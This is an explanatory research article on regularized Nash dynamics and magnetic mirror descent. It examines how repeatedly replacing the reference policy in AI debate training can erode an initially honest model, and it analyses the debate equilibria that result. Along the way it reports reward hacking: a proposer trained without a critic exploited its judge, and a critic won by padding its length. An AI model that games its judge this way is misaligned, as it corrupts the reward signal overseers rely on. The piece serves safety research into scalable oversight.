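# Moving the reference policy in regularized Nash dynamics, and what happens to an honest starting reference

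## Oversight games, Nash equilibrium and the two jobs of a reference policy

Regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD) is an algorithm that trains a program to play a two-player game by having it play against itself. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, used it to build DeepNash, an agent that reached expert human level at Stratego, a board game in which each side hides the identity of its pieces. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) describes a closely related algorithm, magnetic mirror descent (MMD). Both algorithms stabilize self-play by penalizing the learner for its distance from a reference policy, where a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every available action. The penalty also distorts play. One way to remove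 the distortion is to keep replacing the reference with the policy that training has just reached.

Some AI safety researchers also want to train language models with games. In debate, the most relevant proposal here, two models argue in front of a weaker judge, and the hope is that honesty wins. The natural reference policy is the language model from which training starts, which its developers may have chosen because it mostly tells the truth. Replacing that reference during training could lose this honesty. Judging how serious the problem is requires some game theory and a precise account of what debate rewards.

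### Zero-sum games and their equilibria

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Roughgarden (2018), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, writes such a game as a table of numbers, with a row for each of Alice's options and a column for each of Bob's. Each entry is Alice's payoff when they pick that row and column, and Bob's payoff is its negative. In rock-paper-scissors, the entries are 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's options. When both players use mixed strategies, Alice's expected payoff is the average of the entries, weighted by the probability of each row and column coming up together. A policy gives a distribution over options for every situation in which the player has to move, so in a game with a single decision it is just a mixed strategy.

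A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each option a third of the time. The minimax theorem, which von Neumann first proved, explains why such a pair is worth having. Suppose Alice must announce her strategy before Bob picks his. If she announces "rock", she loses. If she can instead announce a probability distribution over the three options, the theorem says that going first does not put her at a disadvantage. The most she can guarantee herself by committing first equals the least that Bob can hold her to by committing first. That number is the value of the game, and Roughgarden shows that the pairs of strategies achieving these two guarantees are exactly the Nash equilibria.

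Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. It is the sum of the payoffs each player would get by switching to the best response against the other's current strategy. Since their current payoffs cancel, this sum is the total they could gain by switching. Suppose Alice plays rock half the time and the other two options a quarter each, while Bob plays all three equally. Bob could switch to paper every time, winning half the rounds and losing a quarter, for a gain of 0.25 per round. Alice can gain nothing against Bob's even mixture, so the exploitability is 0.25. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses this definition and notes that exploitability is zero if and only if the pair is a Nash equilibrium. *Student of Games* (2021) halves the sum, so figures from different papers can differ by a factor of two.

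Many games have more than one equilibrium. In the zero-sum case this causes much less trouble than one might expect, for three reasons.

All the equilibria have the same value, so no player has reason to prefer one to another. Their strategies are also interchangeable. If Alice plays her half of one equilibrium and Bob plays his half of another, the result is also an equilibrium. This follows from the minimax theorem, because Alice's equilibrium strategy guarantees her at least the value of the game against every opponent, whichever equilibrium Bob has in mind. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) points out that this property does not hold for games in general. For example, two drivers are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but they collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

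Finally, the equilibria form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two of them is a third. If two strategies each guarantee Alice the value, tossing a coin between them guarantees it as well. It follows, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) observes, that a game has either one equilibrium or infinitely many. (In a game with several moves the coin has to fall once, before play begins. Averaging two policies move by move is a different operation and can give something else.)

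Which equilibrium the training finds doesn't matter for winning at Stratego, but it can matter for oversight.

### The rules of debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the debate game as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent said the most true and useful things, and each agent tries to maximize its chance of winning. In one example, the question is where to go on vacation. Bob says Bali, Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed these considerations but can weigh each one as it comes up.

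The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that self-play can approximately find these equilibria. They also worry about stability, because the agents might learn honesty, forget how to defend it against dishonest opponents, and then lose the next time an opponent fluctuates toward dishonesty.

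Recent experiments mostly give the two players different roles, a proposer and a critic. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model this way on competition-style mathematics problems. The proposer writes a solution, the critic critiques it, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acts as judge, reading both and voting on whether the proposer's final answer is right. The judge votes eight times, and if six votes go to the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The proposer and critic share one set of weights and differ only in their prompts, so the "pair of policies" in game theory is a single model here, and any reference policy for the pair is also a single model.

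The two rewards sum to one rather than zero, but this difference is unimportant. Subtracting a half from each reward makes debate zero-sum, and *Solving Zero-Sum Games through Alternating Projections* (2020) notes that adding a constant to every entry of the payoff table shifts the value without changing the equilibria. Kenton and colleagues also penalize malformed output and critiques that exceed a word limit. As they describe it, a penalty lowers one player's reward and leaves the other's unchanged, so the game is strictly constant-sum only while both players follow the rules. The word limit is hard to do without. In preliminary runs without one, the critic's text grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favored length.

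Honest play depends on the role. An honest answer is one that is true as far as the model can tell. Irving and colleagues would also count an admission of ignorance if the agent can defend it, since a player who may plead ignorance on any question is useless. An honest critique describes the answer accurately. Kenton and colleagues wrote a prompt for such a critic, the "Honest Broker", which instructs it to confirm correct solutions and attack only material flaws. Another of their prompts asks for the strongest evidence against the proposer, regardless of the solution. An honest critic must also know something that the judge does not. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on code and logic problems in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They found that it improved the judge's verdicts only when the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from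 wrong ones.

The reward treats the two kinds of honesty differently. The following table uses invented numbers to show the proposer's share of the judge's votes.

| | Critic attacks every answer | Critic attacks only false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer gives the true answer | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Proposer gives a false answer | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The proposer does better with the true answer whatever the critic does. The critic gets the remaining votes, so it does better by attacking every answer, true or false. In the only equilibrium, therefore, the proposer gives the true answer and the critic attacks regardless. The critic would lose a fifth of the votes by confirming the true answer. An equilibrium is honest if its answer is truthful, so this one counts as honest even though its critic is dishonest.

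If the judge improves so that it dismisses groundless attacks, the 0.8 becomes 1.0. Both critics then earn nothing against a true answer, and every mixture of the two is part of an equilibrium. These equilibria all have the same value and zero exploitability. The votes don't favor the honest critic over the other one, so if training ends up with the honest critic, the cause is something other than the votes.

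In this table the proposer, at least, has reason to tell the truth, but only because I-told-you-so attacks on false answers succeed with this judge. With other numbers, a false answer could do as well or better. Whether real oversight games have honest equilibria is a question for later, but the theoretical guarantees for debate are already about equilibria. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) define a sound debate protocol as one where, against any opponent, an honest player can get the verifier to accept a true claim with probability above one half and can keep that probability below one half for a false claim. They construct protocols that achieve this with a fixed number of queries to human judgment, however long the underlying computation. These guarantees apply to the game as the verifier scores it, and a training penalty changes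 the score, so exact equilibrium matters for safety as well as for mathematical reasons. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists among its open questions whether debate training reliably reaches equilibrium and whether instability is a real problem.

### Measuring distance from a reference

Both R-NaD and MMD need a way to say how far one policy is from another. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over the same options,

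KL(p||q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) ),

where the sum runs over the options a. It is the average, over options drawn from p, of the logarithm of how much likelier p makes them than q does. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

Suppose a model answers a certain question truthfully 90 percent of the time and falsely 10 percent (distribution ρ), and after some training it answers each way half the time (distribution π). With natural logarithms, KL(π||ρ) is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. In the other direction, KL(ρ||π) is about 0.37, so the order matters and the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. KL(π||ρ) also grows as ρ makes the false answer rarer. It would be about 2.76 if ρ gave that answer one time in a thousand, and infinite if ρ never gave it.

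The reference policy ρ is the policy from which the penalty measures distance. R-NaD papers call it the regularization policy, and Sokota and colleagues call it the magnet. The regularization strength α is the weight on the penalty: instead of maximizing its expected payoff, a player maximizes

expected payoff − α KL(π||ρ).

For a single decision against an opponent whose policy is fixed, the best policy gives each option a probability proportional to ρ(a) × exp(payoff(a)/α). The reference ρ multiplies an exponential of the payoff, and α sets how steep that exponential is.

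Suppose the judge makes a mistake on this question, so that the true answer earns 0.5 on average and the false one 0.7. Without a penalty the player would always give the false answer. With one, the chance of a false answer depends on both α and ρ:

| Regularization strength α | False answers, reference 90% truthful | False answers, reference 50% truthful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 23% | 73% |
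| 0.05 | 86% | 98% |

When the judge rewards the model for lying, the honest reference keeps it truthful in about three cases out of four at α = 0.2, but most of that protection is gone at α = 0.05.

### Steadying play and preserving honesty

In game solving, the reference policy is there because self-play without one tends to cycle. If Bob leans toward rock, Alice shifts toward paper, Bob then shifts toward scissors, and so on. The penalty discourages this chasing, and the reference doesn't need to contain any information about good play. Sokota and colleagues note that with α at zero, a basic form of their method, in which each player repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises its own payoff, is known to cycle or diverge for any step size. They prove that with a positive α and small enough steps, the players approach the equilibrium of the penalized game at an exponential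 rate.

Almost any reference can do this. Perolat and colleagues write that the initial one can be arbitrary as long as it gives every action non-zero probability, a condition known as full support. If the reference gives an action zero probability, the infinite divergence described above prevents any penalized policy from using that action, even when the equilibrium requires it. Their worked example is matching pennies, where equilibrium means choosing heads half the time. They start from a reference that chooses heads 99.9 percent of the time, and the procedure still moves toward the equilibrium. Sokota and colleagues mostly use a uniform reference, which gives every action the same probability and so carries no information about which actions are better.

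Perolat and colleagues' arbitrary reference is harmless partly because of the three facts about equilibria. They assume for simplicity that the equilibrium is unique. If there are several, the starting reference may well influence which one training reaches, but this does not hurt a Stratego player, because all the equilibria have the same value and protect equally well against the worst opponent.

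Developers of language models use the same penalty for a different purpose, which is to discourage the model from exploiting its judge. Their starting model has learned from a large amount of human text and then, usually, from examples of good answers. In the next phase of training, the reward comes from a human or artificial judge, whose mistakes the model can learn to exploit. Kenton and colleagues saw this happen when they trained the proposer without a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. A penalty for distance from the starting model discourages such exploits because they are mostly things that the starting model would rarely say. For this purpose, the choice of reference matters a great deal. Both columns of the table above use full-support references, and either would steady self-play, but at α = 0.2 one leaves the model lying about a quarter of the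 time and the other nearly three quarters.

An honest reference is an initial reference policy, ρ0, chosen for this purpose because it mostly gives truthful answers and arguments. It offers rather blunt protection, because the KL penalty applies to any change in what a model says, including its length, tone and mathematical skill, and cannot single out changes in truthfulness. An honest model can also be wrong. Kenton and colleagues' starting policy solved slightly fewer problems than its judge, which solved about 67 percent of the held-out set, and debate training raised the policy to a peak of about 75 percent. A strong pull toward the starting model would have limited some of that improvement along with any dishonesty. So there are ordinary reasons to let a policy move away from ρ0, even if no one needs an exact equilibrium.

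Exactness is a different kind of reason to move the reference. With the reference fixed and α above zero, training settles at an equilibrium of the penalized game, which in general is not an equilibrium of the game that the judge scores. R-NaD closes this gap by making each solution the reference for the next round. The new reference steadies play just as well as the old one, because it has full support, which is all the algorithm requires. But it is a product of the judge's rewards, including the judge's mistakes, and was not chosen for its honesty. Since the penalty no longer measures distance from the model that people trusted, it is unclear how much of that model's honesty remains at equilibrium.

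## Training against a fixed reference

Suppose two players learn by a simple rule: each raises the probability of actions that currently earn more than its average, and lowers the probability of the rest. Evolutionary game theorists call this rule the replicator dynamics. In continuous time it is

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) × ( q(a) − q̄ ),

where q(a), the action value, is what action a earns on average against the opponent's current policy, and q̄ is the average of q under the player's own policy. The rule is an idealized form of self-play, and R-NaD runs it inside every stage. Without a penalty, it often fails to settle.

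### Why self-play goes in circles

In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins 1 from Bob if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose Alice starts by showing heads 75 percent of the time and Bob 50 percent. Bob does better with tails, so he shifts toward it, and Alice follows. When Alice gets down to 50 percent, which is her equilibrium policy, Bob is at 25 percent. Since he now favors tails, she keeps going and reaches 25 percent just as he returns to 50. The same thing then happens in the other direction until both are back where they started.

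The circle stays the same size. Let H be the sum over both players of KL(π*||π), where π* is the player's equilibrium policy and π is the current one. In this example H stays at about 0.14 forever.

*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that this happens in every zero-sum game that has an equilibrium with full support, for a family of learning rules called "follow the regularized leader". A player using such a rule adds up what each action would have earned so far, then picks the policy that maximizes the expected total minus a regularizer, a convex term that keeps the player from putting all probability on the action with the highest total. With negative entropy as the regularizer, the rule gives the replicator dynamics.

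The proof combines two facts. If we describe each player by the gaps between its actions' accumulated payoffs, the motion preserves volume, so a region of starting points can't shrink to a single point. A quantity like H also stays constant, which keeps trajectories bounded. By a theorem of Poincaré, almost every trajectory then returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence. This result doesn't depend on the regularizer, and the two players can use different ones.

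Mertikopoulos and colleagues note that even while players cycle, each player's average regret, meaning how much more it would have earned with the best fixed policy in hindsight, shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The time average of their play also converges to equilibrium, so one could let the players cycle and keep the average. But neural networks are hard to average, as Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) point out in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*. They also extended the recurrence result to games with several moves and hidden information.

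When a game's only equilibrium is pure, meaning that each player uses a single action, the replicator dynamics converge to it instead of cycling. The table of judge's votes in the previous section describes such a game, so the two debaters there would reach the equilibrium without a penalty. Cycling is a danger in debates where a player has to be unpredictable, for instance when a critic can't check every step of a solution and the proposer could exploit any fixed pattern of checking.

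### One stage of R-NaD

R-NaD stops the cycling by changing the rewards. At the start of a stage it fixes a reference ρ, which consists of a policy ρ_A for Alice and ρ_B for Bob. If Alice plays a and Bob plays b, Alice's transformed reward is

r_A(a,b) − α log( π_A(a) / ρ_A(a) ) + α log( π_B(b) / ρ_B(b) ),

and Bob's is the negative of this. In effect, Alice pays Bob a charge when she plays an action that she now favors more than her reference does, and Bob pays her a charge on the same terms. On average she receives her ordinary payoff, minus α KL(π_A||ρ_A), plus α KL(π_B||ρ_B). In a game with one move each, Bob's charge doesn't depend on what Alice does, so it has no effect on her choice. It is there to keep the game zero-sum.

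Follow-the-regularized-leader already has a regularizer but still cycles. This penalty helps because it applies to every payoff, so it grows along with the total payoff. The regularizer in the learning rule counts only once, so its relative weight fades as the total grows.

The proof of convergence uses the same H that stayed constant in matching pennies, except that π* is now the equilibrium of the transformed game. For a game with one move each, Perolat and colleagues show that

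dH/dt = D − αH.

Here D is the total the players would gain if each in turn used its current policy against the other's equilibrium policy. D cannot be positive, since nobody gains by leaving an equilibrium. In ordinary matching pennies, D is zero because every policy earns the same against a fair coin, and α is also zero, so H never changes. With the penalty, H falls at least as fast as exp(−αt). This makes H a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system comes to rest, and finding one is a standard way to prove convergence. The argument also shows that the transformed game has only one equilibrium, because it works for any equilibrium chosen as π*, and a single trajectory can't converge to two different points.

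Perolat and colleagues set α to 0.2 in the Stratego paper's matching-pennies example, where both players start from a reference of 99.9 percent heads. At the end of the first stage, Alice shows heads 89.6 percent of the time and Bob 26.3 percent.

The guarantee is weaker in games with several moves. In the 2020 paper, the rate for the zero-sum version of the penalty becomes exp(−ζαt), where ζ is a lower bound on the probability that the opponent's moves and chance bring a player to any given decision. In debate, the critic's decision depends on the question and on the exact text of the proposer's answer. Any particular text is extremely unlikely, so the bound would be too weak to be useful, although actual convergence could be much faster.

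The same paper gives a second version of the penalty, which avoids ζ by dividing each player's penalty at a given point in the game by the probability that the opponent and chance lead there. This restores the rate exp(−αt), but the penalties become very large in rare situations, and the authors consider this version less suited to learning from sampled games.

### The update in magnetic mirror descent

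MMD leaves the rewards alone and puts the penalty into the learning step. Given the current policy π_t and action values q_t, the next policy is the one that maximizes

average of q_t under π − α KL(π||ρ) − (1/η) KL(π||π_t).

The term with ρ pulls the policy toward the reference. The term with π_t keeps the step small, and η is the step size: the larger it is, the further the policy can move in one update. If we set the derivative to zero and solve for π, we get the closed form

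π_{t+1}(a) ∝ [ π_t(a) × ρ(a)^{αη} × exp(η q_t(a)) ]^{1/(1+αη)},

where ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the numbers to sum to one.

Take a policy of (0.5, 0.5), a reference of (0.9, 0.1) and action values of (0, 1), with α = 0.2 and η = 0.5. One could read the first action as a true answer and the second as a false answer that the judge wrongly prefers. Then αη = 0.1, and the quantities inside the brackets are

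first action: 0.5 × 0.9^0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.495

second action: 0.5 × 0.1^0.1 × exp(0.5) ≈ 0.655.

Raising both to the power 1/1.1 and rescaling gives about (0.44, 0.56). Without the pull toward the reference, the same step would have given (0.38, 0.62).

If the action values stayed at (0, 1), the probability of the second action would be about 74 percent after five updates, 85 percent after ten and 92 percent after twenty, and it would approach 94 percent. Each update divides the remaining gap in log odds by 1.1. So the reference keeps the policy from always choosing the second action, but in this case the policy would still come to choose it most of the time.

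In a real game the values do not stay put, because the opponent is learning too. Theorem 3.4 of Sokota and colleagues deals with this. In a game with one move each, if both players update simultaneously and

η ≤ α / L²,

where L is the largest payoff in the table in absolute value, then after t updates the sum of KL(π*||π) over both players is at most (1/(1+ηα))^t times what it was at the start. Again π* is the regularized equilibrium. Optimization researchers call this linear convergence, although the error falls exponentially.

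In matching pennies L = 1, so with α = 0.2 the theorem allows a step of at most 0.2, smaller than the 0.5 used above. At that step size, the error bound halves about every 18 updates. With α = 0.05, the largest allowed step falls to 0.05, and halving takes about 278 updates. The halving time grows roughly as 1/α², which is one reason not to choose a tiny penalty. Perolat and colleagues found a similar tension in experiments with a neural network on Leduc poker, a small poker game used for research. They lowered the penalty strength from 1 to various final values. A final value of 0.05 gave the best result, and they report that training could diverge when the value was low.

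### Where training settles

A policy at which MMD stops moving satisfies π_{t+1} = π_t = π. Putting this into the closed form gives

π(a)^{1+αη} ∝ π(a) × ρ(a)^{αη} × exp(η q(a)).

Dividing by π(a) and taking the root of order αη removes the step size, leaving

π(a) ∝ ρ(a) × exp(q(a)/α).

The replicator dynamics lead to the same condition, since they stop when the transformed value q(a) − α log(π(a)/ρ(a)) is the same for every action a in use. Solving for π(a) gives the formula again.

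The previous section used this formula for one player facing a fixed opponent. At the regularized equilibrium it holds for both players at once, and each player's q depends on the other's policy. We can check this at the resting point in the Stratego paper's example, where Bob shows heads 26.3 percent of the time, so heads earns Alice 0.948 less than tails. The formula multiplies her reference odds of 999 to 1 by exp(−0.948/0.2), which gives odds of about 8.7 to 1, or 90 percent heads. Solving both players' conditions numerically for other values of α, with the same reference, gives the following results.

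| Regularization strength α | Alice shows heads | Bob shows heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99% | 99% | 1.99 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 26% | 1.27 |
| 0.05 | 59% | 42% | 0.34 |
| 0.01 | 52% | 48% | 0.07 |

At α = 1, the players' policies stay very close to the reference, and a best-responding opponent would win almost every round against either player. Even at α = 0.01, both policies differ slightly from a fair coin.

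The condition shows why some bias always remains. For any two actions a and b,

π(a)/π(b) = ρ(a)/ρ(b) × exp( (q(a) − q(b))/α ).

If two actions are equally good, the player divides its probability between them in the same ratio as the reference. At a Nash equilibrium with full support, all of a player's actions are equally good, so the condition would make π equal to ρ. If the reference has full support, an equilibrium without full support can't satisfy the condition, because an exponential is never zero. So in a game with one move each, training against a fixed full-support reference ends at an exact Nash equilibrium only if the reference was already that equilibrium.

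Every action that the reference allows therefore keeps some probability, however bad it is. The formula implies that π(a) is at least ρ(a) × exp(−Δ/α), where Δ is the difference in value between the player's best and worst actions. With Δ = 1 and α = 0.2, an action keeps at least about 0.7 percent of its reference probability. With α = 0.05, the minimum falls to about two billionths of the reference probability. The minimum applies to true and false answers alike. A judge that always catches a certain lie will make it rare, but the penalty prevents it from disappearing if the reference gave it any probability.

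By the same reasoning, a player who stays near the reference loses at most α × log(1/ρ(a)) compared with always playing the best response, a. The loss can be large when the reference almost never plays a. If the reference plays it with probability one in a million, the logarithm is about 13.8, and with α = 0.05 the player could lose as much as 0.69. A reference chosen because it rarely lies can therefore leave the policy quite exploitable if the judge rewards lies. The policy is exploitable in this case because it passes up votes it could win by lying, which is also what keeps it honest.

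Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, argue that the bias is avoidable because stable learning does not need a penalty. They use the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, an older rule from evolutionary game theory, in which probability flows toward every action that beats the player's average, in proportion to its advantage:

dπ(a)/dt = [q(a) − q̄]₊ − π(a) × Σ [q(b) − q̄]₊,

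where the sum runs over all actions b and [x]₊ is x if positive and zero otherwise. Unlike the replicator dynamics, this rule can revive an action whose probability has dropped to zero. In zero-sum games it converges to a Nash equilibrium without any reference. With noisy payoffs, play ends up in a region around equilibrium whose size depends on the noise. In Zhang and Stella's rock-paper-scissors experiment, where the payoffs kept changing, it stayed closer to equilibrium than regularized replicator dynamics did. For oversight, the drawback is plain: a rule with no reference has nothing to hold the policy near an honest model, except perhaps the fact that training starts there.

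### Penalizing the reward or the update

*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) summarizes the difference between the two algorithms as R-NaD regularizing the reward and MMD regularizing the policy. In a game where each player moves once, this is mostly a difference in how the update is written. Sokota and colleagues prove that an MMD update is identical to an ordinary mirror descent update (which has no reference term) on the penalized objective, with a step size of η/(1+αη). As the step size goes to zero, mirror descent with KL divergence becomes the replicator dynamics. So for small steps, MMD and a stage of R-NaD follow nearly the same path to the same regularized equilibrium.

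R-NaD and MMD can differ in games with several moves. R-NaD puts the penalty in the reward, so it affects the value of earlier moves. Suppose a proposer can choose between two answers, and one of them leads the critic to write something far from its reference, with a KL divergence of 0.5. With α = 0.2, R-NaD's transformed reward gives the proposer an extra 0.1 on average for choosing that answer, regardless of the judge's verdict. If MMD runs separately at each decision, with action values from the original game, the proposer gets no such bonus, because each player's penalty affects only the decision where it arises.

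The same α and the same reference can produce different equilibria, depending on how the penalties are applied. For a uniform reference, Sokota and colleagues distinguish three kinds. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's penalty applies to its strategy for the whole game. In an agent quantal response equilibrium, it applies separately at each decision. In what they call a MiniMaxEnt equilibrium, both players' penalties enter the rewards, as in R-NaD. One can also use MMD to seek a MiniMaxEnt equilibrium by adding the penalties to its action values, so the algorithm doesn't have to determine the equilibrium.

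In practice, the version of regularized follow-the-leader in the 2020 paper has to estimate a sum that can grow without limit, whereas MMD only has to estimate bounded quantities. Sokota and colleagues report that MMD needed fewer than 1,000 iterations on Leduc poker to reach an exploitability of about 0.08, which the earlier method had reached after 200,000. These results come from two papers, so comparing them isn't a controlled test of where to put the penalty.

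### Whole strategies and single decisions

The theorem for MMD extends to games with several moves, but only if the algorithm works on strategies in sequence form. A sequence-form strategy lists, for each sequence of a player's own moves, the probability that the player would make all of them if given the opportunity. If a poker player raises with probability 0.5 and then folds to a re-raise with probability 0.4, the entry for "raise, then fold" is 0.2. In this form, the expected payoff is linear in each player's list, as it is for a payoff table, so the same proof applies. The penalty at each decision must be weighted by the probability that the player's own earlier moves lead there. Sokota and colleagues prove exponentially fast convergence to the regularized equilibrium in this setting, for both uniform and non-uniform references.

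Large neural networks do not store policies as sequence-form lists. A language model gives probabilities for the next piece of text given the text so far, while a sequence-form list would need an entry for every possible reply. The natural alternative is to apply the MMD update separately at each decision. Sokota and colleagues can show that if this version stops changing the policy, that policy is a regularized equilibrium, but they cannot show that it will stop. Convergence is hard to prove because the value of an action depends on what the player can infer about hidden information. This inference depends on the opponent's earlier moves, so the payoff is no longer linear in the opponent's policy.

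Perolat and colleagues have a proof for policies defined at each decision, but it assumes continuous time. It also uses counterfactual values, which are action values multiplied by the probability that the opponent and chance lead the game to that decision. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (2024) notes that the proof requires exact values, not estimates from sampled play. Debate training fits none of these theorems because it takes discrete steps at individual decisions and learns from sampled debates.

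The evidence for the per-decision version of MMD is experimental, and it is good for small games. Sokota and colleagues ran it with a uniform reference and a step size of α/10 on two small poker games, a version of liar's dice, and a two-by-two version of the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. It converged in all four, the largest of which has 9,300 positions, counting each distinct history of play separately. Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, later tested three variants that also adjust future decisions, beliefs about hidden information or the opponent's next move, and these converged too. That paper builds a planning algorithm for adversarial games on the per-decision update, and its argument that planning improves play explicitly assumes that the observed convergence will continue to hold.

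## Replacing the reference until play is exactly Nash

Training against a fixed reference reaches a Nash equilibrium only if the reference was already one. R-NaD therefore improves the reference in stages. Each stage solves the penalized game and makes the solution the reference for the next stage, with the same α throughout. A stage can solve the game with the replicator dynamics, as in R-NaD, or with the MMD update. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the version with MMD and calls it iterative MMD.

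### A policy that is its own regularized equilibrium

Suppose that a pair of references has full support and that solving the penalized game returns the same pair. The condition for a regularized equilibrium then has ρ on both sides:

ρ(a) ∝ ρ(a) × exp(q(a)/α).

Dividing by ρ(a) shows that exp(q(a)/α) must be the same for every action. So all of a player's actions earn the same against the opponent's policy, neither player can gain by switching, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium. This holds for any α, so the bias disappears even if the penalty stays strong.

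This works because the penalty has zero slope at the reference. If Alice's reference is an even split and she moves one percentage point of probability from one action to the other, the KL divergence is 0.0002. Halving the move halves her gain but divides the penalty by about four. So if any action were better than the others, a small enough move toward it would raise her payoff by more than the penalty, whatever the value of α.

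Yu and colleagues prove the same result for strategies that cover a whole game with several moves, again assuming full support. Without that assumption, the result can fail. If both references in matching pennies are always heads, the penalty rules out tails, so the stage's solution is heads again, as is the solution of every later stage. Yet Bob would win every round by switching to tails.

### Matching pennies, stage by stage

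Perolat and colleagues illustrate the loop with the matching-pennies game from the previous section, where α is 0.2 and both players start from a reference of 99.9 percent heads. In each stage, a player's new log odds of heads are the old log odds plus the advantage of heads divided by α. Solving both players' conditions numerically gives the following results. (The paper prints 89.6 percent for Alice's first stage, a difference of rounding.)

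| Stage | Alice shows heads | Bob shows heads | Exploitability | KL from equilibrium, both players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99.9% | 99.9% | 2.00 | 5.52 |
| 1 | 89.7% | 26.3% | 1.27 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 47.2% | 38.6% | 0.28 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 47.7% | 50.1% | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 49.9% | 50.5% | 0.01 | 0.00004 |

Three stages at α = 0.2 bring exploitability below the 0.07 that a fixed reference gave at α = 0.01. Once play is close to equilibrium, each stage divides the remaining distance by about √(1 + 1/α²), which is 5.1 at α = 0.2.

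The starting reference soon stops mattering. If both players start at 90 percent heads instead, Alice ends the third stage at 49.4 percent and Bob at 50.1 percent, within two percentage points of the values in the table. Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, so every full-support start leads to it.

The table of judge's votes in the first section also has a unique equilibrium, in which the proposer tells the truth and the critic attacks every answer. Suppose that in the initial reference, the proposer gives the true answer 90 percent of the time, and the critic follows an honest policy, attacking only false answers, 95 percent of the time. With α = 0.2, the first stage cuts false answers from 10 percent to about 0.4 percent, and the second cuts them to less than 0.02 percent. But attacking a true answer earns the critic an extra 0.2 of the votes, so each stage multiplies the odds that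 it attacks every answer by about e, or 2.7. The honest policy's probability falls from 95 percent to 88, 72, 49 and 26 percent over the first four stages, and is below 0.1 percent after ten. With a fixed reference, it would have stayed at 88 percent.

So the loop removes both the false answers and the honest critic, for the same reason: neither belongs to the equilibrium.

### Why every stage moves closer to equilibrium

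The table for matching pennies could be a lucky case. The general result is an inequality, Lemma 1 in Yu and colleagues' paper, that holds for every Nash equilibrium z*:

KL(z*||new) + KL(new||old) ≤ KL(z*||old).

Here "old" is the pair of references at the start of a stage, "new" is the regularized equilibrium at its end, and each term is the sum of the two players' divergences. So the distance to z* falls by at least the size of the step from old to new.

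For a game with one move each, the proof needs only the equilibrium condition and a few averages. Let ρ be one player's old policy and π its new one. Taking logarithms of the condition gives

log( π(a) / ρ(a) ) = q(a)/α − c,

where q(a) is the value of action a against the opponent's new policy, and c is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

First, average both sides over actions drawn from z*. On the left, this gives the difference between two divergences:

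KL(z*||ρ) − KL(z*||π) = q(z*)/α − c,

where q(z*) is what the player would earn by using its equilibrium policy against the opponent's new policy. Next, average the same equation over actions drawn from π:

KL(π||ρ) = q(π)/α − c.

Subtracting removes the constant:

KL(z*||ρ) − KL(z*||π) − KL(π||ρ) = ( q(z*) − q(π) ) / α.

We now sum this over both players. The q(π) terms are the players' payoffs when both use their new policies, so they cancel. The q(z*) terms are Alice's payoff when she plays her equilibrium policy against Bob's new policy, plus Bob's payoff when he plays his equilibrium policy against Alice's new policy. Alice's equilibrium policy guarantees her at least the value of the game, and Bob's guarantees him at least the negative of that value. The sum is therefore at least zero, which proves the inequality.

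In matching pennies, every policy earns zero against a fair coin, so the two sides are equal. In the first stage, the distance falls from 5.52 to 0.62. That drop of 4.90 equals the step between the two policies.

Yu and colleagues prove the lemma for any Bregman divergence, a family of distance measures that includes KL. Take a convex function ψ and draw its tangent at a point z′. The Bregman divergence from z′ to z is the height of ψ above that tangent at z:

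B(z; z′) = ψ(z) − ψ(z′) − ⟨∇ψ(z′), z − z′⟩.

The sum of z(a) log z(a) over all actions gives KL divergence, and half the sum of squares gives half the squared distance. The proof uses an identity for such divergences and the fact that the payoffs of a zero-sum game cancel.

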